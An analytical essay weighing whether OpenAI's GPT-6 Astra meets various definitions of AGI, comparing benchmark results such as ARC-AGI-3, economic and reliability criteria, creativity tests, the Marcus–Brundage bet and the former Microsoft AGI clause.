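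Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips, so Huang had a financial reason to say what he did. That justifies asking him for evidence, but it doesn't make him wrong. A bigger problem is that Astra was not clearly the strongest model available. In the tables accompanying OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. If the test were an overall score, Fable 5.1 would have had the better claim.

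### Learning unfamiliar games

The best evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes mainly from what Astra could retain during a game, which takes many separate requests to the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

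With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. Without it, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games, and that its lower scores came mostly from failing to retain what it had already learned.

Astra also learned efficiently. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded the median number of moves among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the test.

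Anyone who judges a system by what it can do can reasonably use the higher score, because people will use Astra with its memory working. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that setup too. But it does not claim that even a score of 99.9% would amount to AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A system could master all of them and still be slow to learn a job such as managing a restaurant.

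Other people who care about learning set a harder standard. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, who thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. He thinks it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Astra plainly fails this test, since OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this failure because it counts only the moves a system makes once a game has begun. Chollet's full definition does take earlier experience into account, so someone could accept both his definition and Astra's score and still agree with Bach.

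Blaise Agüera y Arcas, of Google, reaches the opposite verdict from Bach's because he separates generality from skill. He argues that predicting the next word of any text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. In his view, the first large language models already had general intelligence, though they were not very good. By his definition, Astra is AGI but was not the first. He and Bach could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

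### Doing paid work

OpenAI's charter sets the threshold for AGI at outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In OpenAI's launch tables, Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists as a computer-use test, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6% and 18.1%, respectively. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, so small differences between models deserve little attention.

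The Remote Labor Index is closer to the charter's wording because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. OpenAI's launch tables don't include it.

Astra's 41.4% on professional work counts against calling it AGI under the charter, but neither that score nor its 59.3% measures how much of the economy's work it can do. Tests done on a computer leave out physical work such as washing dishes and repairing roofs. A model that completes 59% of a test's tasks might also be able to do fewer than 59% of jobs, because most jobs include some tasks it would fail.

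The verdict also depends on how reliable the system has to be. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. Even 80% is low for many purposes. If a project has five stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it succeeds only about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so an employer would have to pay somebody to check each stage.

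The economist Basil Halperin had a similar experience with the older GPT-5.6. It moved his music playlists from one service to another, as he asked, but he told Roytburg he had to babysit it for three hours. A tester who looked only at the finished playlists would have given it full marks, but the babysitting would count against it under the charter's "highly autonomous" criterion.

Halperin would look for AGI in interest rates. By his rule of thumb, every extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be somewhere near 10%, and they are far below that. He also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. This is useful evidence about what investors expect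 but weaker evidence about what Astra can do, because investors might think a system very capable and still expect laws or cautious customers to limit its effect on growth.

### Matching a person's abilities

*A Definition of AGI* requires full marks in ten areas of human ability. OpenAI's launch tables cover several of these well, especially mathematics, but the AGI Society reported on 10 September that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Astra has no AGI Score, so it is unknown whether it meets this definition.

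Long-term memory would probably be the most contentious area, because GPT-5 scored zero on it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on finding details in very long documents, but that shows only that it can use text it has been given. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can also keep notes and search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system remembers through changes in its network or through a notepad.

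Hendrycks and colleagues might not accept the notepad, since they turn off search and similar tools when they test memory. Their position is defensible, because a doctor would still diagnose amnesia in someone who keeps an excellent diary and may never miss an appointment. Brockman could answer that an employer would care only about the appointments. Huxiu mentions a more practical limit. Astra loses the shorthand it invents to keep track of a game once the game ends, so it can't build on that shorthand in the next one.

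Social cognition is a larger gap in the evidence. The launch tables include no test of recognising people's feelings or responding well to someone who is upset. Google DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, would require tests of both, along with scores from a representative sample of adults on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to that procedure, but it tests learning and planning rather than social cognition.

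The pass mark also affects the verdict. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age he was very confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would disqualify Astra as AGI under *A Definition of AGI* if it fell within the ten areas, but it would hardly matter under the Levels of AGI, which require a system to succeed at most tasks.

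### Creative work and understanding people

The AGI Society's comparison includes the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain. The entry for Astra is "Prior GPT evidence", so the evidence comes from earlier models, with no result for Astra itself.

Astra has creative results in mathematics. For more than a decade, the best known result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to reduce it to 186. That is new and valuable, though it is unclear from "helped" how much of the idea was Astra's. The launch tables contain much less about the arts. One test is named after string quartets, but it measures how accurately a model transcribes printed music, not whether it can compose.

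Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark. His experience is some evidence, but it is one person's impression, and he doesn't explain how anyone could recognise the spark. The result about primes counts against his claim, unless he could have proved it himself. He may well be right about stories or music, but nobody has tested Astra on them in a way that would show whether he is.

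A more demanding test comes from Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet they made in December 2024. Gary Marcus is a well-known sceptic about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed that success at eight of these ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI:

| Task, shortened | What makes it hard |
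|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Humour and people's motives |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | People's motives |
| 3. Write engaging obituaries without invented facts | Good writing, reliability |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Efficient learning |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Reasoning, reliability |
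| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Reasoning, reliability |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Creativity, autonomy |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Creativity, autonomy |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Creativity, autonomy |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Reasoning, reliability |

The bet allows a system to fail only two tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of tasks 7, 8 and 9. This means the bet requires some creativity, which is unusual. The requirement to understand people is weaker, because a system could fail both the film and the novel tasks and still pass by completing all the others. The bet leaves out physical tasks, and no task requires comforting anyone.

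Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, an online discussion that quotes his comments on the launch. Astra's results suggest it may be close on some of them. For example, its ARC-AGI-3 score is good evidence that it is close on video games. It also put a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, into a form that a computer could check, but task 10 requires success with 20 papers out of 20. A stronger internal OpenAI model had found the proof, and the AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems don't all belong to Astra.

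Critics say the list is too hard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and criticizes Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, for switching to them when he answered Huang. The objection is fair for tasks 7 to 9, since most educated adults will never write a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize. Asking for a decent short story, which many adults can write, would test creativity at an ordinary human level.

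### Which disagreements concern creativity or emotion

| Standard | Verdict on Astra | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: able to attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, like much earlier models | How little skill is enough |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | Memory, and tasks without fixed goals |
| Bach: learns well from far less reading | No | Efficiency |
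| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | Probably not | Reliability and autonomy |
| Huang in March: creates a $1 billion company | Not shown | Autonomy |
| *A Definition of AGI*: matches an educated adult in every area | Unknown | Probably memory |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not at launch, according to Marcus | Creativity, reliability and understanding people |
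| Goertzel: has a creative spark | No | Creativity |

Most of the dispute about Astra therefore has little to do with creativity or emotion. Even if everyone defined AGI by analytical ability alone, Bach would still object to the amount of training, and the charter's standard would still require more reliable work. Creativity is central only for Goertzel and the Marcus–Brundage bet. No verdict depends on whether Astra feels anything, and emotional skill is hardly an issue either, although Johnson criticises the charter for valuing economic productivity above care and ethical judgement.

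This doesn't mean that Astra is creative or good with people. Most people arguing about it used standards that barely measure either ability, so they had little occasion to disagree about Astra's creativity or social skill. If a definition gave both abilities the same weight as reasoning, we couldn't reach a verdict until somebody tested them.

### What depends on the wording

For several years, a large amount of money depended on what OpenAI and Microsoft meant by AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would announce it prematurely.

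OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by a profit threshold of about $100 billion, which they could at least measure. The figure was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive, so it had more to do with paying investors than with any theory of intelligence. Under this definition, a model that could comfort dying people or write a great novel would not count as AGI unless it could also generate that much profit.

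From October 2025, an expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI, and the revenue-sharing agreement depended on its decision. According to OpenAI (2025), the panel's approval would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if it came before 2030. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service also lasted only until AGI. Had OpenAI released Astra that winter and declared it AGI, billions of dollars might have depended on the choice between the 62.7% and 99.9% figures.

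The new April terms in OpenAI (2026) made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and set it to end in 2032. They also capped OpenAI's total payments, which no longer depended on AGI. So by September, Brockman could talk about an AGI era without changing what either company owed. When a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied, according to Huxiu, that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept.

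Forecasts are just as sensitive to wording. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but did not expect a 50% chance of fully automating labour until 2116. The surveys predate Astra, and both forecasts are now out of date. Still, the two forecasts are 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

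The bet between Marcus and Brundage avoids much of this trouble because it names the tasks, the date and the pass mark, and leaves close cases to judges. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would normally need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in early 2025, but they and Brundage were at least judging the same outcome.

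A regulator would have to be equally specific. If a law required a licence to release an AGI, it would cover ordinary chatbots under Agüera y Arcas's definition, but under a strict reading of *A Definition of AGI* it might not cover Astra, however dangerous Astra was. OpenAI's safety rules avoid this problem by naming particular abilities. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It restricted what users could ask Astra to do without first having to decide whether Astra was AGI.
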